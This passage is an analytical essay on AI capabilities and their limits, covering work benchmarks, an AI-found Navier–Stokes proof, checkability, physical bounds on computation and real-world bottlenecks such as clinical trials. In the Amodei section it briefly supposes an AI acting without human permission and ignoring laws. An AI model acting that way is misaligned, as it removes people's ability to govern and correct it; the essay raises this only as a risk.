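Tests built from paid work show a similar gap, but it is closing quickly. The Remote Labor Index consists of freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with what a paid professional delivered, and count it as a success only if they think a client would accept it as at least as good. When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%, about six times as many, though part of the gain came from better software around the model. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable.

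Results also depend on which work the testers choose. OpenAI's GDPval selects occupations by their weight in the economy. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call that a mistake, because many ordinary tasks aren't worth the price of the best models. Their test, described in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect AI to matter most, such as chip design, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, yet they rate it as bad at software engineering.

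ORGWorld tests 18 models under several conditions that exams leave out. It simulates nine-hour workdays in which responsibilities change and the agent has to follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of these days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). Thirteen of the other models completed fewer than 20%. The colleagues are simulated too, so the test is still some way from real office work, but 69.6% is a strong result for a task of that length.

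The last comparison is between written tests and laboratory work. By mid-2025, AI models did very well on written biology tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Shen Zhou Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory. A random half could use AI models, while the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. With so few successes, the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore rules out a transformative benefit but not a useful one, and it covers only models that are now more than a year old.

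### Where the ability carried over

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof that their solutions always stay smooth or that they can break down. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to this problem, which shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds even if the outside force on the fluid is smooth. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours.

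If all the agents ran the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work, or about a century. Over that many steps, the chance of making no errors, pⁿ, is practically zero at any realistic error rate. The result was still correct because a computer could check the proof line by line, which kept false steps out of the finished version.

Like an exam, this case left out some of the work of research, because the Clay Institute had already found the problem and stated it exactly. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work. If Buckmaster is right, people also contributed to the choice of approach, which is the part of research that exams are least able to test. Even so, nobody had known the answer for over two decades, though strong mathematicians had tried to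 find it. Going from competition problems with known answers to a problem like this is about as large a step as there is in mathematics, and the ability carried over. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge, again with heavy use of AI, released a proof of breakdown with no outside force, in a version that a computer can check. Terence Tao describes it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026).

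Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) how Anthropic's Claude, supervised by one engineer, ported it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig, so Claude ported nearly 49,000 lines a day. A person who ported a thousand lines every working day, which would be very fast, would need more than two years.

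Anthropic owns Bun, so Sumner is not a neutral source, but Bun is public and anyone can run it. The port was a long task with real users. Its goal was clear, though, because the new program had to do whatever the old one did. Bun also had a large collection of automatic tests, so Claude could find out within minutes whether a change had broken something.

Everyday programming gives a less spectacular example with better statistics. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave 17 models 21 real tasks in Rails, a popular framework for building websites, with three runs per task. Fable 5.1 solved 58 of its 63 runs, or 92%, in a median time of 5.4 minutes. It solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once, and it must have solved 18 or 19 of them all three times, because the task it never solved accounts for three of its five failures. So it was inconsistent on only one or two of the 20 tasks it could solve.

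### Cheap, fast and exact checking

In all three cases, someone could find out whether the answer was right without much cost or delay, and with little room for argument. This changes what an unreliable agent can do. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is one in a thousand, 10,000 attempts will almost certainly include a success (the chance of none is about 1 in 22,000), and a perfect check will find it. Without any check, about ten of the 10,000 answers will be right, but there will be no way to tell which.

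A good but imperfect check is much less help than one might expect. If it accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones, then the share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

For p = 0.001 and f = 1%, this comes to 9%, so 91% of what the check accepts is wrong even though it catches 99 out of 100 wrong answers. When the agent usually succeeds, at p = 0.9, more than 99.8% of what the same check accepts is right. The harder a task is for the agent, the more accurate the check has to be. This may be why AI has surpassed people the most in mathematics, where proof checkers exist, and not in strategy or design.

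Even a proof checker can confirm only that a conclusion follows from the definitions it is given, so people have to judge whether those definitions describe the problem they meant. After OpenAI's AI produced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, physicists OpenAI had appointed reviewed and affirmed the computer-checked version. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, notes that the written proof, which OpenAI had not released, ran to 1,147 pages.

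The failures mostly fit the same pattern. No program can tell Epoch whether a chart is too cluttered. In the biology trial, an experiment does eventually show whether it worked, but slowly and at some expense, and a novice may not be able to tell what went wrong. (Delays of this kind come up again with the time that action takes.)

Checkability doesn't always predict whether agents succeed. Code that serves AI models to users is fairly easy to test for correctness and speed, yet OpenAI's agents succeeded with it only a quarter of the time. A good check isn't enough if the agent can't produce a good attempt, or if the tests don't cover what matters. Fable 5, on the other hand, completed nearly a sixth of the freelance projects, many of them in fields such as design and video where quality is a matter of judgement. Checkability seems nearly essential for very long tasks and for tasks well beyond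 what an agent can usually do, but for shorter tasks it mainly makes success more likely.

### Are easily scored tasks the least like work?

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less it resembles "the complex, contextual work that defines professional practice". In law, for example, sorting requests by subject is easy to score because there are clear right answers, while preparing a court filing, the task whose automation would change the profession most, is hard to score because reasonable lawyers disagree about strategy. They conclude that people who follow benchmarks will keep overestimating AI's effect on the world. They think the only sure way to measure usefulness is to build the application and test it with professionals.

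Epoch's results support them. The models there did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than at open-ended ones, and even those that led the benchmarks could not match an employee. But the Navier–Stokes proof and the Bun port are hard to reconcile with the argument as it stands. Proving theorems and maintaining large programs are the core of two professions, and in both a computer can check much of the work. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor described AI's impact on real software engineering as apparently modest. That description is out of date now that AI writes nearly all the code at many companies.

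Their argument is stronger as a claim about the work AI leaves to people. If AI takes over the parts of a job that are easy to check, people will spend more of their time on the rest, such as deciding what to build and judging whether a client will be happy with it. High scores on easily checked tasks would then be an increasingly poor guide to ability at the remaining work.

The boundary between checkable and uncheckable tasks also moves, because it depends partly on how much effort people have put into making tasks checkable. Most published proofs are still in ordinary prose, and turning one into a form that a computer can verify used to take specialists years. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. AI can similarly write tests for software, which can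 bring more work within reach of the next model. It is much harder to see how anyone could write a test for whether a merger is wise or a treaty will hold. The check on such decisions is their outcome, which arrives years later and only once.

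## Working out the physical limits on thinking

An agent has to run on a physical machine that uses energy, takes up space and can't send signals faster than light. Each of these facts sets a limit that physicists can calculate. The limits mean little until we compare them with what chips do now and with what a human brain does on about 20 watts.

### The heat from erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that a computer that erases one bit of information must release heat of at least

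E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature (300 K) this comes to 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule pays for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. Experiments have confirmed the principle, according to *The Shared Prosperity Internet* (2026), a paper on future communication networks.

The laws of motion never merge two different states of the world into one. If a computer resets a bit to 0 whatever it was before, information about the old value must pass into the random motion of the surrounding molecules, which is heat. Reversible operations lose no information, so there is no minimum amount of heat they must release. NOT is reversible, because flipping a bit twice restores it. AND, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, is irreversible, because a 0 could have come from any of three pairs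 of inputs.

A computer can avoid Landauer's limit by using reversible steps, which Charles Bennett showed in 1973 are enough for any computation. A reversible computer recovers the energy it uses for each step, and engineers have built circuits of this type that waste considerably less energy than ordinary ones. *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, a 2000 paper by the physicist Seth Lloyd, explains why John von Neumann was wrong to guess that every logical step must waste the amount of energy set by Landauer's limit.

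The energy requirement doesn't disappear entirely, because noise flips bits in any real machine and removing each error takes kT ln 2 of energy. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) also points out that energy accounting can overlook erasure. A machine with a supply of blank memory can copy data into it while releasing almost no heat, but somebody had to blank the memory first, and once it is full the machine has to either stop or erase some of it.

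Cooling the machine saves energy overall only if its surroundings are also cold. The minimum energy for an erasure is proportional to T, so at 3 K, roughly the temperature of deep space, an erasure needs about a hundredth as much energy as at room temperature. On Earth, a refrigerator has to pump the heat back up to room temperature, and even a perfect one uses enough energy to cancel the saving.

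### How fast a machine can change state

To take a step, a computer has to move into a state that is fully distinguishable from the last one. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that in quantum mechanics this takes a time of at least

t = h / 4E

where h is Planck's constant (6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds) and E is the machine's average energy above the lowest it can have. A machine that flips back and forth between two states can make 4E/h changes per second. One that runs through a long series of different states can make half as many, or about 3 × 10³³ per second for each joule.

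The proof assumes an isolated system. Earlier work had used the spread in a system's energy instead of the average, which seemed to let a machine with little energy but a huge spread run at any speed. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, showed that the bound combining average and spread is tight. For any values of the two, some starting states come arbitrarily close to the bound, so those quantities alone can't give a stricter limit.

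E is the energy the machine contains, not the energy it turns into heat. Splitting the work among parallel processors doesn't raise the total speed, because each processor gets less energy and runs proportionally slower.

Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in 1962. It is mc²/h, where m is the machine's mass and c is the speed of light. This gives about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram. Lloyd reports that other physicists criticised the derivation, partly because it misinterpreted the uncertainty relation between energy and time. The dispute makes little difference to the estimate, since applying 4E/h to the same mass gives a number only four times as large.

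### Memory and distance

The Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, limits how much information fits in a region of radius R that contains total energy E, including the energy locked up in mass. In bits, it is

I = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

where ħ is h divided by 2π. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the bound is 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. A human brain has somewhere between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, so it would be nowhere near the bound even if each synapse stored thousands of bits. Ćirković and Radujkov, in *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*, prefer a bound based on surface area, partly because it takes gravity into account. For an object of this size, that bound is far looser still.

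The speed of light limits how quickly the parts of a machine can work together. A signal needs at least 2R/c seconds to cross a machine of radius R. At the 1.83 GHz clock speed of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, light travels 16 centimetres per clock cycle. Crossing a 300-metre data center takes a microsecond, or about 1,800 cycles. In a machine spread around the Earth, a signal along the surface to the opposite side takes at least 67 milliseconds. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) puts the brain's response time at about 100 milliseconds. A planet-sized mind that needed information from all its parts before acting would therefore react about as fast as a person. Crossing a machine that surrounded the Sun at the Earth's distance would take nearly 17 minutes, a difficulty that *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational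 Zones* (Scharf and Witkowski, 2023) also mentions.

An agent can avoid some of this delay by placing copies of itself where it expects to need them. The copies can react locally, but they can't all share the latest information, and Takahashi notes that it may be impossible to guarantee that they agree within a fixed time if even one fails. So the delay restricts how far a large system can act as a single mind, but it doesn't limit the total amount of thinking.

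Reversible computing does not change the limits on speed, memory and delay. More operations per second still require more energy, more memory requires more energy or more space, and a shorter delay requires a smaller machine.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd combined these limits for a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, about the size of a laptop. If all its mass were available as energy, E would be mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and 4E/h would come to 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Lloyd estimated the memory from the number of distinguishable states that much energy could take as light filling a litre, and got about 2 × 10³¹ bits, far below the Bekenstein bound. A bit could flip roughly ten billion times while light crossed the machine, so its parts would have to work mostly in parallel, with little communication between them. Compressing the machine would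 let the parts communicate more often relative to their operations, but would reduce its memory. At the extreme it would be a black hole that performed as many operations per second but held only 4 × 10¹⁶ bits.

Nobody could build this computer. Its memory would be a plasma at about 590 million kelvin, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun puts out.

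Lloyd also considers a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus, and estimates that it could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. That rate also depends on almost perfect reversibility. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than 150 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

### How much better silicon can get

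Present chips are far from any of these bounds, more because of engineering than fundamental physics. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) breaks down the energy use of ordinary silicon chips. A 16-bit floating-point operation (a FLOP, such as one multiplication) takes about 0.15 picojoules, or trillionths of a joule. Fetching one bit from external memory takes about 5 picojoules, so fetching a 16-bit number takes more than 500 times as much energy as multiplying it. Chips are usable only because they do many operations on each number they fetch.

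Chips also have to get rid of heat. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, most of which leaves through about eight square centimetres of silicon, several times the heat per area of a kitchen hotplate. Stacking layers of circuits would shorten the wires, but each layer adds heat but hardly any surface to remove it from. A bit that has to survive thermal noise needs 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum energy.

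Combining these factors, Ho and colleagues estimated that silicon chips could become about 200 times as efficient as the H100, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40 to 1,000 times. If efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years, as it had been, a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years from 2023. The estimate excludes reversible circuits, optical connections and designs that compute inside the memory, so it is an upper limit for only one technology.

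### A gigawatt against 20 watts

Suppose a data center has one gigawatt, or 10⁹ joules per second. At Landauer's limit and room temperature it could perform

10⁹ / (2.87 × 10⁻²¹) = 3.5 × 10²⁹ bit erasures per second.

Some of the power never reaches the chips. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) gives a formula for the usable share. If 90% of the power survives conversion losses and the cooling system removes four joules of heat for each joule it uses, the share is 0.9 × 4/5, or 72%, which lowers the figure to 2.5 × 10²⁹. A loss of that size hardly matters here, so the comparisons below ignore it. (Whether anyone can get the chips and the power is a matter for the next check.)

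The same gigawatt would run about 1.4 million H100s, which together perform 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. Each FLOP on 16-bit numbers erases between 16 and 64 bits, according to Takahashi's rule of thumb. At 64 bits per FLOP, Landauer's limit would allow 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP per second, about four million times what the H100s achieve.

The brain is harder to measure, because nobody knows which of its processes matter for thinking. The most thorough attempt is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), for which he consulted more than 30 experts. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹. The main range of plausible estimates is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

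The estimates vary so much mainly because they depend on how closely a computer has to imitate a neuron. A simple model takes 13 operations per neuron per millisecond, which for 10¹¹ neurons gives about 10¹⁵ operations per second. A neural network trained to imitate one detailed neuron takes about ten million operations per millisecond, which gives 10²¹ per second for the whole brain. The most detailed model that Carlsmith lists would need around 10²⁴. Carlsmith stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus, and that the experts who agreed to talk may have leaned towards low numbers.

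| FLOP per second to match one brain | Brains matched by a gigawatt of H100s | By silicon at its estimated limit | At Landauer's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 140 million | 29 billion | 540 trillion |
| 10¹⁵ | 1.4 million | 290 million | 5.4 trillion |
| 10¹⁷ | 14,000 | 2.9 million | 54 billion |
| 10²¹ | 1.4 | 290 | 5.4 million |

These figures compare arithmetic only. A computer also needs enough memory, fast enough access to it, and software that perhaps nobody knows how to write.

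Landauer's limit applies to the brain as well. At body temperature, 20 watts allows at most 6.7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. The data center's limit is about 50 million times higher because it has 50 million times the power. This comparison doesn't depend on any theory of how neurons work, but it does assume that the brain does little reversible computing.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) argues that the brain is already close to the physical limit on energy efficiency. It estimates that the brain performs at most 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and assumes that each one erases 128 bits. At that rate, the brain would need at least 2.4 watts. Since it spends about 3 watts on computing and communication, it would be within 30% of perfect efficiency. The 128-bit assumption is weak because it comes from high-precision computer arithmetic. Ho and colleagues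 mention estimates that put the brain's precision at around 4 bits, which would lower the minimum to about 0.15 watts. But even if the brain were as efficient as an irreversible machine can be, a machine could outdo it by using more power.

The uncertainty about the brain makes it hard to judge today's hardware, since a gigawatt of H100s might match anything from one brain to a hundred million. It matters much less for the physical limits, which are millions of times above one brain even in the bottom row.

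Physics does rule out infinite thought. Ćirković and Radujkov calculated how many bits a civilisation could process if it turned a whole planetary system, star included, into energy and used it at the temperature of deep space. With half the energy recovered, the answer is a few times 10⁶⁹. A reversible computer could do more with the same energy, but its memory would still be finite, and a machine with finitely many states must eventually repeat itself. For comparison, all the people who have ever lived can't have erased more than roughly 10⁴² bits by thinking. Anyone worried about a superintelligence should find little comfort in a ceiling that high. (The same energy budget does protect some secrets, because guessing a long enough encryption key would exceed it.)

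### Could other limits be closer?

Much of a machine's advantage may be speed. In the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that transistors switch billions of times per second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times per second. If imitating one firing took a thousand transistor steps in a row, a machine could still think 10,000 times faster than a person. They present this as a claim about what physics permits, and agree that nobody knows how many transistors imitating a neuron's firing would take.

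Walsh objects to arguments of this type by saying that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy answers that the Intel 286, a 1980s processor, was too slow to recognise live speech but could have done it if sped up. Each is right about some tasks, because extra speed makes a task possible only when there is already a method that works but takes too long.

Walsh uses Dunbar's number to support the idea that intelligence may have limits arising from its own complexity. Primates with larger brains tend to live in larger social groups, and the pattern suggests that a human can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships. That limit couldn't have been derived from the speed of light, and thinking machines may run into similar limits. However, Dunbar's number is a doubtful precedent for a limit near human level, because it rises with brain size and a skull doesn't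 restrict the size of a machine.

Walsh also points out that endless improvement can have a finite total. If each generation of AI gains half as much as the one before, as in 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., intelligence never more than doubles. Yampolskiy correctly replies that shrinking gains can also add up without limit, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., but such a total can still grow too slowly to matter. This one needs more than 12,000 terms to pass 10. Neither series is evidence about AI.

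The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a more specific list of ceilings. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of the same computing power. Training data may lack what an AI needs to learn some skills, especially knowledge that people never put into words. An AI that improves itself could also stall before reaching any of these ceilings because of a flaw in the system it started from. Ord notes that people sometimes assume, without saying so, that an intelligence explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then reason as if the resulting AI would know everything.

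These nearer limits are a better reason than Landauer's limit for doubting that AI will far surpass us, but they are less certain to hold. The limits of silicon and neural networks apply only until somebody finds an alternative, and an AI could help find one. The limit on training data may be harder to escape, because no amount of extra computation can recover a fact that left no trace in the data.

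## Counting the time and materials that action takes

Concrete takes about four weeks to reach its design strength, however fast the AI that ordered it can think. Acting on the world takes experiments, materials, machines and other people's permission, and extra intelligence doesn't automatically supply any of them. An input like these is a bottleneck if it limits the result no matter how much intelligence is added. Finding a bottleneck is mostly a matter of counting what a task needs, but it is harder to judge how far a very clever agent could get around it.

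### Finding the slowest input

Suppose a team of engineers developing a better battery spends 70 weeks on reading, design and analysis, 20 weeks testing cells and 10 weeks waiting for a permit, one after the other. The slowest input is the one that would save the most time if its speed doubled. Thinking twice as fast would save 35 weeks, while doubling the speed of the tests would save 10 and doubling the speed of the permit would save 5. The order of the steps also matters, because if the engineers could wait for the permit while they design, a faster permit would save nothing.

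Now an AI takes over the thinking and does it instantly. The tests and the permit still take 30 weeks, so the project runs only 3.3 times faster. In general,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the share of the project's time that thinking takes and s is how many times faster the thinking becomes. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. For the battery, f is 0.7. Thinking ten times as fast gives a speed-up of 2.7, a hundred times as fast gives 3.26, and infinitely fast gives 3.33. A superintelligence would therefore finish in 30 weeks, and a system that merely thinks ten times as fast as the engineers would finish in 37.

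The speedup depends heavily on f, the share of a project's time spent thinking, when f is large. With instant thinking, a project that is 90% thinking runs ten times faster, and one that is 99% thinking runs a hundred times faster. So an error of nine percentage points in estimating f can change the forecast tenfold.

The formula also covers only the time one project takes. With enough test equipment, a thousand AI-run teams could develop a thousand batteries in the same 30 weeks. And it holds the tests and the permit fixed, though a clever agent would try to change them.

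### Intelligence saturation

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. Konrad Kording is a neuroscientist and Ioana Marinescu a labour economist. They divide production into intelligence work (I), which somebody could do remotely, and physical work (P), which needs bodies, machines or presence. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, even though they take a lot of thought. Total output is

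Y = (τ·P^ρ + (1 − τ)·I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where τ (tau) is the weight of physical work, between 0 and 1, and ρ (rho) describes how easily one kind of work can replace the other. If ρ is positive, plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If ρ is negative, the two are complements, like a cook and a recipe.

Suppose P stays fixed while I grows without limit. When ρ is negative, I^ρ is 1 divided by an ever larger number, so it shrinks towards zero and leaves

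Y = τ^(1/ρ) · P

Output levels off at a fixed multiple of the physical work. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. In a shorter essay, *Intelligence saturation*, Kording gives the example of a baseball player with an infinitely clever brain, who would still miss some balls because human muscles are only so fast.

With ρ = −1 and P = 1, the model becomes the speed-up formula, with τ in place of 1 − f and I in place of s. Kording and Marinescu's baseline is milder, with ρ at about −2/3 and τ at 0.2. The table shows the results of their formula for four values of ρ from the paper. Physical work stays at 1, and output starts at 1.

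| ρ | Output when I = 10 | When I = 100 | When I = 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| −2/3 (baseline) | 4.4 | 8.7 | 10.5 | 11 |
| −0.1 | 6.0 | 33 | 163 | about 10 million |
| 0.25 | 6.9 | 56 | 487 | none |

Any negative ρ produces a ceiling on output, but a ceiling of ten million times present output would hardly matter. Whether the ceiling matters depends on the size of ρ, which Kording and Marinescu say nobody has measured directly. They took their baseline from estimates of how easily American factories replace workers with machines, and chose τ to illustrate a possible path for wages. The model therefore shows how output could level off, but is only weak evidence of the level it would reach.

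Kording and Marinescu also point to history. Information technology added at most about one percentage point a year to economic growth in the 1990s and 2000s, while the price of computing halved roughly every two years. In late 2024, generative AI saved American workers an average of 1.4% of their working time. Both facts are consistent with saturation, but they are equally consistent with slow adoption, and the chatbots of 2024 could do little work unsupervised.

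Physical inputs grow, but slowly. By Kording and Marinescu's figures, American capital input grew 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024, a rate that doubles it in about 21 years, while the price of having AI do a given task halves about every six months. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) uses a similar formula but counts computers and robots as physical capital. That seems right for chips, since they have to be built before a model can run on them.

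### What thinking has to wait for

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggests that we ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a particular task and how soon. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, lists five things that could limit those returns:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.
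- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than we can.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and governments. Amodei thinks these have held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
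- Physical law sets absolute limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy for erasing a bit.

Amodei expects intelligent agents to find ways around most of these over time, but not around physical law. For example, scientists might learn to use cells in a dish for experiments that now require live animals. Unlike the other constraints, human ones are ones an agent can simply ignore. Amodei assumes an AI that wouldn't want to break laws or harm people, and says that without this assumption we are back to talking about risks. A forecast of when AI will cure a disease should therefore include the time it takes to get permission, but that delay offers little protection against an AI that is willing to act without permission.

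Some people, including Narayanan, want to keep the human bottleneck. He expects AI to take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, leaving people the work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise but still essential. He thinks people need this role to stay in control.

Narayanan and Kapoor's contrast between AlphaZero and self-driving cars shows how much the outside world can slow learning. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, learned chess in 2017 by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours. At an hour a game, a person would need 5,000 years. The program learned so fast because the rules describe chess completely and a computer can run them perfectly. A driverless car has to deal with ice, roadworks and other drivers, and its makers have to collect much of that experience on real roads, where mistakes can kill. In the United States, there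 is roughly one road death per 80 million miles driven. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each cover 200 miles a day would need 400 days to drive that far, and it would have to drive much farther to show that the cars are safer than people.

### Drugs and trials

People debate these limits most often in medicine, partly because AI companies so often promise to cure disease. Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, reports that clinical trials take about seven years and cost more than a billion dollars per drug. Suppose finding the drug takes another five years. If AI does that part instantly, the total falls from twelve years to seven, which is about 1.7 times as fast.

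Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target in the body and design a molecule against idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The company had a candidate after about 18 months, in early 2021. That candidate, later named rentosertib, is one of the best-known AI-designed drugs, but it took more than four more years to get results from a mid-stage trial, which *Nature Medicine* published in June 2025. The trial gave 71 patients the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 in the placebo group. This is promising, but only 18 people took the highest dose, and a drug normally needs a much larger trial before approval.

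Teslo also cites "Eroom's law", the observation that the number of new drugs per dollar of research has fallen for decades while the tools of biology have improved enormously. (The name is Moore's law, about the growth of computing, with "Moore" spelled backwards.) The trend is good evidence that better science doesn't guarantee cheaper drugs, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the better science. Teslo notes that the decline has eased in the last decade, partly because genetics helps companies choose better targets.

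Amodei agrees that trials are slow, but blames much of the delay on weak drugs. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it is worth taking. A drug that works very well shows its effect in fewer patients, and regulators approve it sooner. The mRNA vaccines against COVID took nine months. Amodei thinks about a year per drug is possible, which would remove most of Teslo's seven years.

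The vaccines had advantages that few drugs will share. Governments paid for them in advance, and the epidemic quickly infected enough people in the placebo groups to show that the vaccines worked. A trial of a treatment for ageing has to continue until people age, unless somebody finds a reliable early sign that the treatment works, as Amodei acknowledges. Cost can be an obstacle too. Teslo describes "baby KJ", an infant whom doctors saved with a gene-editing therapy made for that one patient. Scientists know how to do the same for other children, but manufacturing the therapies is too expensive, partly because of regulation. A smarter AI could lower those costs, but knowing more about genes wouldn't be enough.

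### Ways around the slow input

A smarter agent may need fewer experiments. If one compound in 1,000 works and chemists test them one at a time, they need about 500 tests on average. If they can mix compounds, ten tests are enough. They number the compounds in binary and assign each test a digit position. Each test mixes all the compounds that have a 1 in that position, which is about half of them. A positive result means the working compound's number has a 1 in that position, and a negative result means it has a 0, so the ten results identify the compound. The ten tests can run at the same time, so the search takes as long as a single test. The method fails if the compounds interfere with each other, and greater intelligence doesn't shorten the test itself.

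Amodei's forecast for biology relies on the same distinction between how long an experiment takes and how many can run at once. He estimates that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. One reason is that key discoveries often came from insight and could have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, because a very large number of projects can run at once but each still needs several rounds of experiments.

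Simulation can replace some experiments. AlphaFold, another DeepMind program, predicts the shape of a protein in minutes or hours, where laboratory work could take months or years. But AlphaFold learned from shapes that laboratories had spent decades measuring. A simulation can replace later experiments only if somebody knows the rules, as in chess, or has already collected enough data to learn them.

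An AI doesn't need a body to use physical inputs. Amodei imagines a virtual biologist that designs experiments and has laboratory robots or people carry them out. This could keep good laboratories busy around the clock, although it doesn't make cells grow faster.

The agent can also choose another route. The battery engineers might pick a chemistry that needs no permit, and an agent that wants money can write software instead of building a factory. This is probably the strongest reply, because a bottleneck limits one method and most goals can be reached by several. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that the limits on Amodei's list can't be sped up or circumvented. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that ways to do so exist. We can often check whether a particular goal depends on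 a particular bottleneck. For example, clinical trials are necessary for getting a drug approved but not for winning an argument online.

### AI research as a test case

AI research seems ideal for fast thinking because its experiments run on computers, but a shortage of computers can still slow it down. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026), Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, said that even in 2024 the main constraint on OpenAI's research was its supply of GPUs, the chips that run AI experiments, and not the number of researchers. On the *No Priors* podcast in November 2026, he rejected the usual argument for a sudden leap, which applies the speed-up formula to the researchers: automating 50% of their work would double the speed of progress, automating 90% would make it ten times as fast, and automating 99% would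 make it a hundred times as fast.

McGrew estimates that labs now use their GPUs about 35% as effectively as they could to make discoveries. Full automation might raise this to 90%, a one-off gain of about 2.6 times. McGrew compares this gain to the step from GPT-4o to models such as o3 that reason before they answer. Going from 90% to 99% would add only another tenth. These are rough guesses, because nobody has measured how much labs could discover with the best possible use of their GPUs. That maximum could also rise. If researchers find a way to run an experiment on a tenth of the chips, the same GPUs can support ten times as many experiments.

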